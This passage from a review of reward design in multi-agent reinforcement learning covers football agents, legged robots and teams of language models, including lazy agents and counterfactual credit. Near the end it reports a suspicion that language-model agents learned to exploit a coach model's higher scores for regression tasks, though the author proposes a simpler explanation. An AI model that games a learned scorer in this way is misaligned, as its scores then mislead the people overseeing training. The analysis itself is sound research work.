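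Teamwork again followed a period of ball chasing. The researchers measured division of labour as the share of time in which exactly one player on a team was within 2 metres of the ball. This share fell during the first 24 hours, as both players crowded around the ball, and later rose above 0.85. After about five hours, moving the ball changed a player's decisions 40 times as much as moving its team-mate did. By the end, it changed them less than 5 times as much.

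By then, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of those travelled more than 10 metres. Players also received long passes in better positions. The researchers measured this with off-ball scoring opportunity, a statistic from professional football. It is high when a player without the ball controls an area that a pass can reach and from which a goal is likely.

The passing test gave a more modest result. A player started deep in its own half, with a team-mate on one wing. Early in training, it kicked towards the team-mate's side less than half the time. By the end it did so 60% of the time, only slightly more often than the 50% it would get by always kicking forward and choosing a side at random.

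This study includes the most direct test of whether a team needs a reward for cooperation. Alongside the standard version, the researchers trained teams with two extra rewards, one for kicking the ball towards a team-mate and one for controlling more of the pitch. Each version had three populations of 16 players. The teams with the extra rewards generally played worse, and in the best of them the ball moved towards the goal about 30% more slowly. Most of the other behaviour statistics were about the same.

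So these two cooperation rewards were unnecessary and may have done harm, though others might work better. The behaviour comparison used only the best agent from each version, so any differences could be due to chance.

The same tests showed how much the players depended on other help. With the drills but only sparse rewards, they learned to score but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall. Without the drills, they rolled along the ground in two of the three runs. In the third, they learned to run but fell on the ball to hit it with their hands.

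The standard version may also have encouraged some cooperation. Liu and colleagues label one of its dense rewards "closest velocity to ball", which suggests that only the player nearest the ball could earn it. If so, the reward gave the second player no reason to chase the ball too, which helped to divide the labour. The drill of kicking to a distant point also teaches most of the movement needed for a pass.

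### Which measures show cooperation?

Later experiments don't show the same sequence. Samtani and colleagues used the same statistics as the 2019 football study, in almost the same game, and found that speed towards the ball rose, dropped sharply, and then climbed steadily for the rest of training. When they compared two versions of their team, the one that passed more also ran at the ball faster. Teams that spread out more did not pass more.

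The agents may have kept chasing the ball because their reward for approaching it had a fixed weight, which didn't fall when approaching stopped being useful. This would fit the idea that evolving the weights ends ball chasing, but the two experiments also differed in their learning algorithms, opponents and amounts of training. Long passes still became as frequent as long interceptions, so a team can learn to pass while continuing to run at the ball.

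The learning team's opponents had trained one-against-one and could not see their own team-mates, so any passes between them were presumably accidental. By the end of training, the learning team passed more often than these opponents, both overall and over long distances. This comparison is better evidence of cooperation than a rising pass count alone, although the learning team had also practised two-against-two and the opponents had not.

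Each common measure can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with cooperation.

| Measure | What else can raise it |
|---|---|
| Number of passes | Accidental touches among players crowded around the ball |
| Distance between team-mates | One player standing idle |
| Long passes | Harder kicks that a team-mate happens to reach |
| Influence of a team-mate's position | Avoiding the team-mate |
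| Passes in a staged situation | Always kicking to one side, if the team-mate only ever appears there |
| Wins with unfamiliar team-mates | One player good enough to win alone |

The fourth row applies to counterfactual policy divergence. Suppose a player kicks left with probability 0.8 when its team-mate is on the left and 0.2 when the team-mate is on the right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, is

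0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.83

A player that always prefers the side away from its team-mate gets the same score as one that prefers its team-mate's side with the same probabilities. This could matter in practice, because the humanoids tended to kick away from their team-mates early in training. The measure shows that a player takes its team-mate into account, but a staged situation is needed to show whether it does so helpfully.

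Measures from professional football have similar problems. *How does AI play football?* (Scott, Fujii and Onishi, 2021) analysed who passed to whom in Google Research Football. The study ran 5,250 matches between 15 versions of a learned team and checked which passing statistics correlated with a higher skill rating. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Statistic | Correlation with skill |
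|---|---|
| Total shots | 0.77 |
| Share of passes completed | 0.62 |
| Total passes | −0.50 (not statistically significant) |
| Betweenness, average over players | 0.72 |
| Betweenness, spread between players | 0.65 |
| Lowest PageRank in the team | −0.91 |

Betweenness counts how often a player lies on the shortest passing route between two others. PageRank estimates how likely the ball is to end up with a player after many passes. Better teams completed a larger share of their passes but didn't attempt more. Scott and colleagues suggest that the player with the lowest PageRank is usually the goalkeeper, and that the teams learned to keep the ball away from the goalkeeper.

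They interpret a large spread in betweenness as a sign of balanced passing, following earlier work on football, but a small example suggests the opposite. If three players all pass to one another equally, every route is direct and all three have a betweenness of 0. If A and C pass only through B, then B has a betweenness of 2, counting the routes in both directions, and the others still have 0. The team that depends on B has both a higher average and a larger spread. The stronger teams may therefore have relied more on a few players.

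They also compared the teams with three leading Japanese sides. The best learned team was closer to the professionals than the worst one on both betweenness measures, but not on several others. But as in Kurach and colleagues' experiments, a single learner controlled only the active player, and its team-mates were scripted. The passing network shows how that learner used its team-mates, so it isn't evidence that several learners had learned to cooperate. The 15 versions also came from only three training set-ups, with five saved from each, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent teams would.

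### Passing between real robots

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved this kind of team play onto real robots in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*. They trained four-legged robots in simulation to play two attackers against one defender, then ran the same policies on real robots without further training. The robots first learned to walk, dribble and kick. A separate policy then chose one of these skills and a direction five times a second.

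The attackers and the defender took turns training. Whenever the score of the side in training passed a set threshold, with a draw counted as half a win, its current version joined a pool of opponents and the other side began to train. The first pool contained random players and a scripted defender that always walked towards the ball.

The attackers learned more elaborate teamwork as the defenders improved. In one match, an attacker waited for the defender to approach, then passed to its team-mate, which had already moved forward. In a later match, an attacker blocked the defender's path so its team-mate could get past and send the ball forward. On a real 10-by-8-metre pitch, the robots passed and scored against the scripted defender, and in another match one robot set up a goal for a human team-mate.

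Su and colleagues state that they gave no explicit reward for coordination. Their reward table shows that this is only partly true:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Scoring | 1,000 |
| Conceding | −1,000 |
| Ball going out | −500 |
| Ball's position and speed towards the opponents' goal | Weight of 1 each |
| Approaching the ball, for the nearest team-mate only | Weight of 0.3 |
| Being too close to another robot | −3 |
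| Opponent close to the ball | −5 |

Only the team-mate nearest the ball earns reward for approaching it, and both lose reward if they get too close to each other. These terms encourage a basic division of labour, in which one robot fetches the ball while the other keeps its distance. The robots still had to discover passing and blocking. With two attackers against one defender, a free team-mate is also easier to find than in an even match.

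The same attackers sometimes passed and sometimes ran alone, depending on the defender's reaction and the position of the ball. This fits the explanation that passing helps only when an opponent can stop the dribbler. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and the researchers did not report how often the attackers passed against each kind of defender.

In their ablations, robots with separate skills won 98.3% of 1,000 matches against a stationary opponent, compared with 37.5% for robots whose single policy controlled the joints directly. In some runs without the kicking skill, the robots never learned to score. These results show, as the humanoid experiment did, that agents need to move competently before they can work as a team. They don't show which rewards led to passing, because the researchers never removed the reward terms one at a time.

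During training, the robots lost a skill that seemed useful for teamwork. Early on, they sometimes stopped a pass and controlled it. They later gave this up because turning to face the passer and then turning back took too long. Dribbling or kicking the moving ball straight away was faster. Like the capture the flag agents that stopped following a team-mate, the robots dropped a cooperative-looking habit because it didn't help them win.

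Two-legged robots are also learning the skills that such play requires. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to move, dribble, kick and stop a ball, starting from about 2.5 hours of human movement. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 97% of kicks and 83% of attempts to stop a pass, and it also worked on a real robot. But it has no team-mates and performs whichever skill it is commanded to. A team of such robots would need another policy to decide when to pass, much as in the four-legged system.

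## Why do some rewards produce teams that attack more than they defend?

A reward of +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding weights goals at both ends equally, but it doesn't guarantee balanced play. Teams that learn from it often attack before they defend, and some never defend. Others hardly attack, like the five-a-side teams that kept the ball without moving forward. A team's style also depends on how much each risk changes its chances of scoring and conceding, which depends heavily on its opponents.

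### The break-even rule

Suppose a defender can stay back or join an attack. Joining raises the team's chance of scoring by Δa and its chance of conceding by Δc. If a goal pays w_s and conceding one costs w_c, joining changes the expected reward by

w_s · Δa − w_c · Δc

Joining therefore increases the expected reward when w_s · Δa is greater than w_c · Δc. Any dense reward the move earns on average adds to the total. The table uses illustrative values of Δa = 0.02 and Δc = 0.05, with w_s = 1.

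| Reward | Change from joining the attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 | Stay back |
| Conceding counts a quarter as much | 0.02 − 0.0125 = +0.0075 | Join |
| Equal weights, plus progress bonuses averaging 0.04 | −0.03 + 0.04 = +0.01 | Join |

The choice switches when conceding counts 0.4 times as much as scoring, because 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

A progress bonus can have the same effect as a smaller penalty. CHECKPOINT, from Kurach and colleagues, gives the team 0.1 for each new region it reaches with the ball. If the extra attacker helped the team reach one more region in 40% of attacks, it would add an average of 0.04 per attack. CHECKPOINT gives nothing for stopping the opponents, so a defender gets no direct credit for holding a good position. The published goal differences don't show whether this made teams neglect defence, since a 4–3 win and a 1–0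 win count the same.

Dense rewards don't have to favour attack. The reward for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal turns negative when the ball rolls back towards the players' own goal, so it also gives them a reason to clear the ball. Gu and colleagues rewarded their four defenders for reducing danger near the goal.

Unequal weights on scoring and conceding can also reward both teams for playing an open game, even though neither becomes more likely to win. With equal weights, each team's reward is zero for both a 5–5 draw and a goalless draw. If conceding counts a quarter as much as scoring, each team's reward for the 5–5 draw is 5 − 1.25 = 3.75.

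Discounting can favour attack even when the reward weights goals scored and conceded equally. A counter-attack takes time, so the goal a team risks conceding usually comes later than the one it hopes to score. Suppose the team would score 5 seconds after the decision, or concede 15 seconds after it. With γ = 0.993 and ten steps a second, the goal scored counts for about 0.70 of its full value and the goal conceded for about 0.35, so conceding matters half as much.

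In practice, a lower discount factor had the opposite effect in the eleven-a-side experiments by Song and colleagues. Teams with γ = 0.995 or 0.99 became more averse to conceding than those with no discounting. The researchers suggest that large errors in the learned value estimates made the players pessimistic, which may have outweighed the effect of timing.

### What happens when the weights change

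The best measurements come from Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*. They trained a single policy to control the four outfield players in five-a-side Google Research Football, while a script controlled the goalkeeper. Before each training match, the system drew new reward weights for ten behaviours and gave them to the policy as an input. A designer can therefore change the trained team's style by changing these weights, without retraining it.

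Sun and colleagues then set one weight at a time to 0 or 1, keeping the other adjustable weights at 0.5. At each setting, they ran 1,000 matches against the same opponent model, whose style varied at random. The arrows show the change as each weight rises from 0 to 1.

| Weight | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for conceding | 1.87 → 2.72 | 10.91 → 1.02 | 22% → 54% |
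| Reward for scoring | 1.39 → 3.55 | 2.52 → 1.28 | 34% → 59% |
| Reward for winning | 2.82 → 2.40 | 1.35 → 1.53 | 53% → 57% |
| Formation, from deep to advanced | 1.26 → 2.90 | 1.14 → 8.51 | 28% → 31% |

Removing the penalty for conceding made the team neglect its defence, as the break-even rule predicts. But the team also scored fewer goals, 1.87 a match instead of 2.72. One likely reason is that it had fewer chances to attack, because it won the ball only about 14 times a match, compared with 20 when the penalty was at its maximum.

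As the weight of the reward for scoring rose, the team also scored more and conceded about half as many goals. The break-even rule describes a single decision in which a player has to accept a risk to gain a chance. Over a whole match, a good attack can keep the ball away from the team's own goal, and a good defence can start new attacks.

The formation results show a clearer trade-off. At the middle setting, the team scored about 2.5 goals and conceded about 1.5. Compared with a deep formation, that is about 1.2 more scored and 0.3 more conceded, which is worthwhile unless a goal conceded counts about four times as much as a goal scored. Moving further forward added only another 0.4 goals scored but about 7 conceded, which is worthwhile only if a goal conceded counts at most about 6% as much as a goal scored.

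These results come from one network responding to different inputs. Separate teams, each trained with a single set of reward weights, might learn to play better under an extreme reward. The experiment is still direct evidence that changing the reward weights can change how much a team defends.

### Opponents that don't punish risk

If opponents rarely score from the space that attackers leave behind, Δc is small and going forward raises the expected reward even with equal weights. Song and colleagues trained eleven-a-side teams that all settled on one such style. When the scripted opponent had the ball, all ten outfield players moved into the opponent's half. This often left the opponent offside, and the team used the free kick to pass to a team-mate charging at the goal.

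The researchers describe this strategy as purely offensive, although moving up to catch opponents offside is also a way to defend. The strategy worked because the scripted opponent sometimes failed to detect offside positions. A reward that ignored conceded goals also led to a high win rate in the run that had failed with equal weights. Against this opponent, the team could leave its own half almost empty without losing many matches.

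A later experiment suggests that the opponent can matter more than the reward. Song and colleagues trained a series of teams, each against a mixture of earlier teams and the scripted program. Every team had the same reward, which gave goals a weight of 5 and added small individual terms, including one for staying close to an opponent.

The team from generation 16 kept two players back and lost to the scripted program. The next team gave up defending and beat it. Song and colleagues explain that the defensive players still couldn't stop the program's well-developed attack, so training returned to the style that exploited the program's offside errors. The researchers eventually replaced the program in the pool of opponents with strong teams from other training runs.

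The wins and losses were measured, but the evidence for the change in style is a pair of images from selected defensive situations. Averaging the number of players who stayed behind the ball over many matches would show whether those images were typical.

In Song and colleagues' separate five-a-side experiments, teams trained with the same equal weights played too cautiously, probably because they rarely scored and often conceded early in training. Once a team can score, a flaw in the opponent's defence may make attacking seem to carry almost no risk. This could explain why the eleven-a-side teams all attacked too much.

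### Learning to score before learning to defend

In two-against-two football, Liu and colleagues let the weights on scoring and conceding evolve separately. Early in training, the penalty for conceding fell towards zero across the population, making it much less important than the reward for scoring. It rose again towards the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents first learn to score and then add defending.

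The early fall is surprising because a match in this game ends with the first goal, so scoring wins it and conceding loses it. Since the evolutionary process selected agents by match results, it would seem best for them to give equal weight to scoring and conceding.

A smaller penalty for conceding may have let beginners keep attacking while they were still bad at it, and so learn to score sooner. Once opponents became dangerous, agents that ignored the risk of conceding would lose more matches, so a larger penalty would help.

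This explanation fits the curves, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. A weight can also spread by chance, because agents copied networks and settings together, so a weight that did nothing to improve play could spread with a good network. Comparing populations with a fixed penalty, an evolving penalty and no penalty would help separate these possibilities.

The behavioural evidence is weaker still. Liu and colleagues didn't report a direct measure of defending, such as how often a player got between the ball and its own goal. Interceptions, the nearest substitute, stayed about the same. The finding therefore mainly concerns what the agents' rewards emphasised, and only indirectly how they played.

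Defence is also hard to learn without credible attacks to practise against. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a single goalkeeper for the commercial game EA SPORTS FC 25. They point out that a goalkeeper faces only a few important situations in a full match, so they worked with a professional goalkeeper to design practice scenarios such as corner kicks.

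The trained goalkeeper conceded at a rate of 25.25% against an experienced human player, compared with 29.10% for the game's built-in goalkeeper. It still had weaknesses in particular situations, succeeding 28.4% of the time in one scenario that experts had identified as a problem. Extra practice there raised its success rate to 77.6%, while its performance in the main training scenarios fell from 90% to 88%.

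After that practice, the goalkeeper's success rate in a second problem scenario fell from 13.8% to 0.1%. It rose to 60.4% when the goalkeeper then practised the second scenario. So the goalkeeper needed to face each kind of threat to learn to stop it. A learning team has the same difficulty if its opponents never attack in a certain way, however large the penalty for conceding.

### Should a leading team become cautious?

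Rewarding goal difference and rewarding victory can favour different policies. McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, studied timed games in which the final score difference determines whether a team wins, draws or loses. They note that the policy with the best chance of winning may not have the highest expected score difference, and that the best policy generally depends on the current score and the time left.

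Under the break-even rule, how much risk a team should take can depend on the score. Suppose a match has time for at most one more goal, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A team leading by one gains nothing by scoring again but loses 1 if it concedes, so it should refuse any added risk of conceding. A team trailing by one gains 1 if it scores and loses nothing more if it concedes, so it should accept any risk that improves its chance of scoring.

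*Diversity is Strength* combines both kinds of reward. A team receives 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, plus 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. A team leading 1–0 would gain 1 by scoring again but lose 3 by conceding, 1 for the goal and 2 because the win would become a draw. Taking the risk therefore raises its expected reward only if the increase in its chance of scoring (Δa) is more than three times the increase in its chance of conceding (Δc).

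The table gives the same threshold for each score and reward. "Above 3" means Δa must be more than three times Δc for the attack to be worthwhile.

| Reward | Leading by one | Level | Trailing by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal difference | Above 1 | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Winning only | Never pays | Above 1 | Always pays if it adds a chance to score |
| Goals and result, as in *Diversity is Strength* | Above 3 | Above 1 | Above 1/3 |
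| Goal difference, paid only to the winner | Above 1 | Always pays if it adds a chance to score | Makes no difference |

The last reward comes from Song and colleagues' list of terms for encouraging attack. On its own, it gives a team 1 for scoring a late winning goal when the score is level, with no penalty for conceding one. This gives the team a reason to gamble at 0–0 even if it's much more likely to concede than to score. Adding the ordinary goal reward reduces this bias because conceding is then penalised.

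We can deduce that a reward for winning makes a leading team cautious, but none of these football experiments tests this directly. Matches in Liu and colleagues' game end at the first goal, so no team has a lead to protect. Song and colleagues calculated returns only up to the next goal in their main eleven-a-side experiments, so their players had no reason to treat a 1–0 lead differently from a goalless match.

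The players also need to know the score and the time. The 217-number description that worked best against the scripted opponent left out the state of the match. Song and colleagues added it for later training against other learned teams. Sun and colleagues' policy received the score and the time remaining, so it could in principle change its approach during a match.

In their results, raising the reward for winning increased the win rate from 53% to 57%, while the average goal difference fell from 1.47 to 0.87. This is the kind of trade-off McMillen and Veloso describe. But with 1,000 matches at each setting, the four-point difference in win rate is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

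The team also conceded slightly more goals, which seems to suggest that it was not playing more cautiously. But it could have defended its leads more carefully and taken more risks when behind, and the averages would hide this difference because they combine both situations. To test the deduction, researchers would have to compare the team's formation and shots at each score, under larger and smaller rewards for winning.

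### Setting a style on purpose

Sun and colleagues also used their adjustable policy to imitate six familiar tactics. A language model converted written instructions into reward weights, and they tested 30 instructions per tactic, with ten matches per instruction. All-out attack produced more goals and shots than balanced play but won less often, because the team conceded more goals and drew fewer matches. "Park the bus", which packs players into defence, led to a very high share of draws.

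Designers can also choose styles between these extremes. When Sun and colleagues varied four of the weights in steps of 0.05, the corresponding statistics changed smoothly and almost in proportion. They ran 1,000 matches at each step, which gives much stronger evidence than a few recorded matches.

Another option is to vary the reward by position. In their benchmark study of Google Research Football, Song and colleagues suggest halving forwards' penalty for conceding and defenders' reward for scoring. A forward then benefits from joining an attack when Δa is more than half of Δc, but a defender benefits only when Δa is more than twice Δc.

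If Δa = 0.02 and Δc = 0.03, a forward gains 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005 by joining the attack, while a defender who joins loses 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. This encourages a sensible formation, but the forward also joins an attack that lowers the team's ordinary goal reward by 0.01. Song and colleagues say that role-based rewards encourage formation, but they don't report a separate test of how much the rewards change it.

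A defensive reward can encourage players to move forward. One of the policies that Song and colleagues released, *group_pressure*, presses opponents high up the pitch. The benchmark study's example of a reward for this style subtracts 0.1 times a player's distance from the ball. If that applies at every step, a player who averages half a unit from the ball loses 0.05 per step, or 150 over a 3,000-step match. The players could then learn to put much more weight on staying near the ball than on scoring or preventing goals.

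An eleven-a-side football study released five policies with different styles and compared them on eleven measures, including shots, tackles, interceptions and formation. The researchers collected these figures from matches between the policies and rescaled them for a chart. The chart can show that the styles differ but not how much each reward term contributed, because the policies also had different opponents and starting points.

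Choosing opponents sometimes worked better than adding reward terms. When Song and colleagues rewarded passing, players passed more, but most of the passes were unnecessary and many lost the ball. A penalty for losing the ball discouraged passing, and it was hard to balance the two terms. When they instead trained a team against the *group_pressure* opponent, the team learned to pass well. They found that a simple reward for goals was enough with opponents like this. This fits the earlier explanation that players pass when dribbling stops working.

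*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used small style rewards to create varied defences for an attacker to train against. Its main method turns formal descriptions of a task into rewards. In the football tests, one attacker tried to score against five defenders and a goalkeeper. The defending team received +1 for winning the ball and −1 for conceding, plus a style reward with a weight of 0.001 at each step.

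The style reward encouraged one of four ways to defend:

- **Low block:** players stay near their own penalty area.
- **Medium block:** players defend further forward and avoid retreating into the penalty area.
- **Pressing:** the three outfield players nearest the ball approach it.
- **Zonal defence:** each player covers an area that moves with the ball.

Even this small weight can decide between two similar options. Suppose a low block wins the ball 50% of the time and concedes 10% of the time, while pressing wins it 70% of the time and concedes 25%. Without a style reward, the low block earns 0.40 and pressing earns 0.45, so the defenders learn to press even though they concede more often. If staying deep earned a raw style reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, it would add 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, raising the low block to 0.50 and making it the better choice.

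The evidence that these defences differed is indirect. Rafieioskouei and colleagues trained an attacker against low-block, medium-block and pressing teams, then tested it against new teams that included zonal defenders. In one scenario, the attacker's median score fell from 47 goals in 100 attempts to 37. In another, with two defenders starting in front of it, the score rose from 40 to 44. The new teams had also learned with a different algorithm, so even the fall can't be attributed to their style alone. Measuring the defenders' positions with and without the style reward would be a more direct test.

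*The Role of a Reward in Shaping Multiple Football Agents' Behavior* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2023) also studies how reward shapes players' behaviour in simulated football, using the AI World Cup robot-soccer environment.

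## Does the choice matter in the same way for teams of language models?

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train teams of language models that solve problems by writing to each other. A sparse reward is given to the whole team if its final answer is right, while a dense reward scores each turn or each agent's contribution to the result. Few studies compare the two directly, and most of those use mathematics problems or small puzzles. Dense reward has usually added a few percentage points of accuracy on these tasks, whereas in football, teams often learned nothing without it. A more serious problem with rewarding only the final answer is that one agent may stop contributing.

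### From a match to a conversation

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how the basic terms apply to teams of language models. An agent's observation is the prompt it receives, its action is its complete reply, and the episode ends when it reaches the turn limit. All the agents share one reward.

Many of these teams learn with a policy-gradient method called GRPO. The team attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO compares the attempts:

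A = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

An attempt's advantage, calculated from its reward, determines how strongly training reinforces it. If one of four attempts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) explains that in MAGRPO, a version of GRPO for teams, every agent in an attempt receives the same advantage.

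If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the team learns nothing, as in a goalless football match. But pretrained models often succeed before any team training. In *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, given only written instructions, solved 16% of Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes onto targets). At that rate, a group of four attempts has about a 50% chance (1 − 0.84⁴) of including at least one success. By comparison, the untrained footballers in the earlier illustration scored about once in 65,000 attacks.

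The agents still need to practise together. When Zhao and colleagues trained two smaller agents separately and then paired them on a route-finding task, the agents succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 96% for agents trained as a pair.

### Puzzles with and without turn-by-turn scores

Zhao and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. In the route-finding task, Plan-Path, a tool agent writes a program that prints a list of moves across a 10-by-10 grid. A planning agent checks the list and decides which moves to make. Each agent receives a team reward plus a reward of its own at every turn.

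| | Dense reward | Outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | 1 at the goal, otherwise the share of the starting distance covered that turn (never below 0) | 1 for success, otherwise 0 |
| **Planning agent** | 0.1 for valid format, 0.1 for a legal move, 0.8 for a move on a shortest path | 1 for valid format |
| **Tool agent** | 0.1 for valid format, 0.1 for moves that run without error, 0.8 for not ending up further from the goal | 1 for valid format |

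Suppose the team starts ten squares from the goal. With dense reward, the planning agent earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for a step along a shortest path and 0.2 for a legal step in the wrong direction. With outcome-only reward, it earns 1 for either step if the attempt fails. The agent receives the format reward every turn, so the outcome-only version isn't completely sparse. But once every reply has a valid format, the format reward cancels out in the comparison between replies.

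The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the 8-billion-parameter team solved, with one network playing both roles.

| Task | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4×4) | 72 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Sokoban | 16 | 93 | 96 |
| Plan-Path | 71 | 89 | 93 |

Dense reward added at most four points, even though in Plan-Path it relied on a program with access to the shortest path. The learning algorithm made a much bigger difference in Sokoban, where standard GRPO reached only 30%. GRPO is meant to compare replies to the same prompt, but after the first turn each attempt has a different conversation history. Zhao and colleagues instead sampled four replies from each agent at every turn, compared those four, and continued with the best one.

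These results don't show what happens when a team almost never succeeds at first. A pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models solved no Sokoban puzzles before training and only 10–11.5% afterwards, even with dense reward. Training that pair with only an outcome reward would be much closer to the football experiments.

The agents learned different jobs. When Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network for each role in Plan-Path and then swapped the networks, the success rate fell from 96% to 6%. The dense reward may have encouraged this specialisation by giving the two roles different incentives, but Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the swap with outcome-only reward.

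### Lazy agents among language models

*ReMA* (2025) splits mathematical reasoning between a meta-thinking agent, which plans and gives instructions, and a reasoning agent, which carries them out. The agents alternate, and every turn receives the same advantage, based on the final answer.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this training produced lazy agents. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written. The researchers measured a turn's influence by hiding it from the model and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero.

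They traced part of the problem to the learning algorithm, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns, T. Suppose two conversations reach the right answer with the same advantage, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter conversation and 1/4 in the longer one. Training therefore favours the shorter conversation, and conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short.

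Zhang and colleagues state that short conversations also have the advantage when the answer is wrong, but their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller T makes the penalty larger too. The bias towards laziness should therefore come mainly from problems the team already gets right.

Their own method removes the division by T and gives each turn its own advantage:

A(turn) = A(final answer) + α · influence + β · restart

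The influence term measures how much the next turn depends on this one, averaged over similar turns in other attempts. The restart term applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier work and starts again. It is +1 if doing so makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks for two model sizes.

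| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Pair, final-answer reward (ReMA) | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Single model, final-answer reward | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Pair, reward for each turn | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The pair did worse than a single model when trained with final-answer reward and better when trained with the new method, but the new method changed both the algorithm and the reward. On four of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 50.0% with the smaller model. Accuracy fell to 43.6% without the influence term and 45.0% with the division by T restored, so both changes seem to have helped. Two of those four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

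Both agents' influence grew under the new method, but the method rewarded influence directly, much as TiZero rewarded passing, so the growth isn't independent evidence of teamwork. A misleading turn can also have a large influence on the next one. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the extra contributions were useful.

### Removing an agent to measure its contribution

Language-model teams make difference rewards much easier to calculate than football does. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. To judge the Thinker, they also ran the Solver alone:

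Thinker's credit = R(both agents) − R(Solver alone)

| Solver alone | Solver with Thinker | Shared reward | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A Thinker that contributes nothing therefore gets no reward, even when the team's answer is correct. The Solver's reward combines the team's result with the result it gets alone, because without a Solver there would be no answer to compare.

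The new reward gave higher accuracy than the shared one in 13 of 18 comparisons, covering four models and five benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.2 points. When the researchers repeated the test with a different learning algorithm and two models, the new reward gave higher accuracy in four of ten comparisons, lower accuracy in three and the same accuracy in three. One of those models' accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The new reward also used more computation because the Solver had to answer extra times.

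Li, Tian and colleagues note that the shared reward remained competitive especially where the Solver could already solve many problems alone. In such cases the Thinker's credit is often zero, so it has little to learn.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) applies the same idea to single decisions. In some tasks the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next, so a designer can rerun the conversation from any turn with a different reply and compare the final results. Each decision then gets its own credit, even though the only reward comes at the end.

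### Who scores the turns?

Scoring a line of reasoning is harder than reading the ball's position in a football program, so *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) uses another language model as a coach that rates every action from 0 to 10. In one task, a Data Engineer prepares files, a Modeler trains a prediction model, and an Analyst produces the predictions. If the Modeler can't find a file that the Data Engineer should have saved, the coach can give the Data Engineer a lower score.

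They tested the team on classification tasks, which ask for a category, and regression tasks, which ask for a number.

| Successful runs | Before training | After 11 passes through the training tasks | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (16 runs) | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Regression (8 runs) | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The coach gave all three agents higher scores on regression tasks, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference, which would explain why only classification got worse again.

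But the agents couldn't choose which tasks they received. A simpler explanation is that the learning algorithm compared scores across all tasks. An ordinary action in a regression task would then score above average and be reinforced, while an equally good action in a classification task would score below average and be discouraged. Comparing scores only within each type of task would test this. The evidence of a decline is also thin, at two runs out of 16 in a single training run. The reported gains are relative to the untrained team, so they don't show whether the coach's scores worked better than a final reward.

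A designer can limit how much a biased scorer affects the reward. In another method from Li, Tian and colleagues, the Thinker and Solver grade themselves and each other, but these grades change an agent's reward by less than 0.2. A right answer gets +1 and a wrong one −1, so generous grades can't raise the reward for a wrong answer above the reward for a right one. The results were close to those with the shared reward.

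Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, chose a task in which a program can calculate what a message is worth. Each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. Pᵢ is the probability that the correct option is best, given only what agent i knows. The team's surprisal is

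Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

and a message is worth the amount by which it reduces Φ. If it raises one team-mate's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, it is worth log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2. Repeating a rating that everyone knows is worth nothing, and inventing one brings a penalty.

This is almost potential-based shaping, with −Φ as the potential, but Chen and colleagues don't penalise truthful messages that temporarily mislead the team. An agent could share a fact that lowers a team-mate's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 without penalty, then earn a reward of 1 for a second fact that raises it back to 0.5. The reward for running towards the ball has the same flaw, although here an agent has only a limited number of facts to share. A small penalty for each statement also reduces the incentive.

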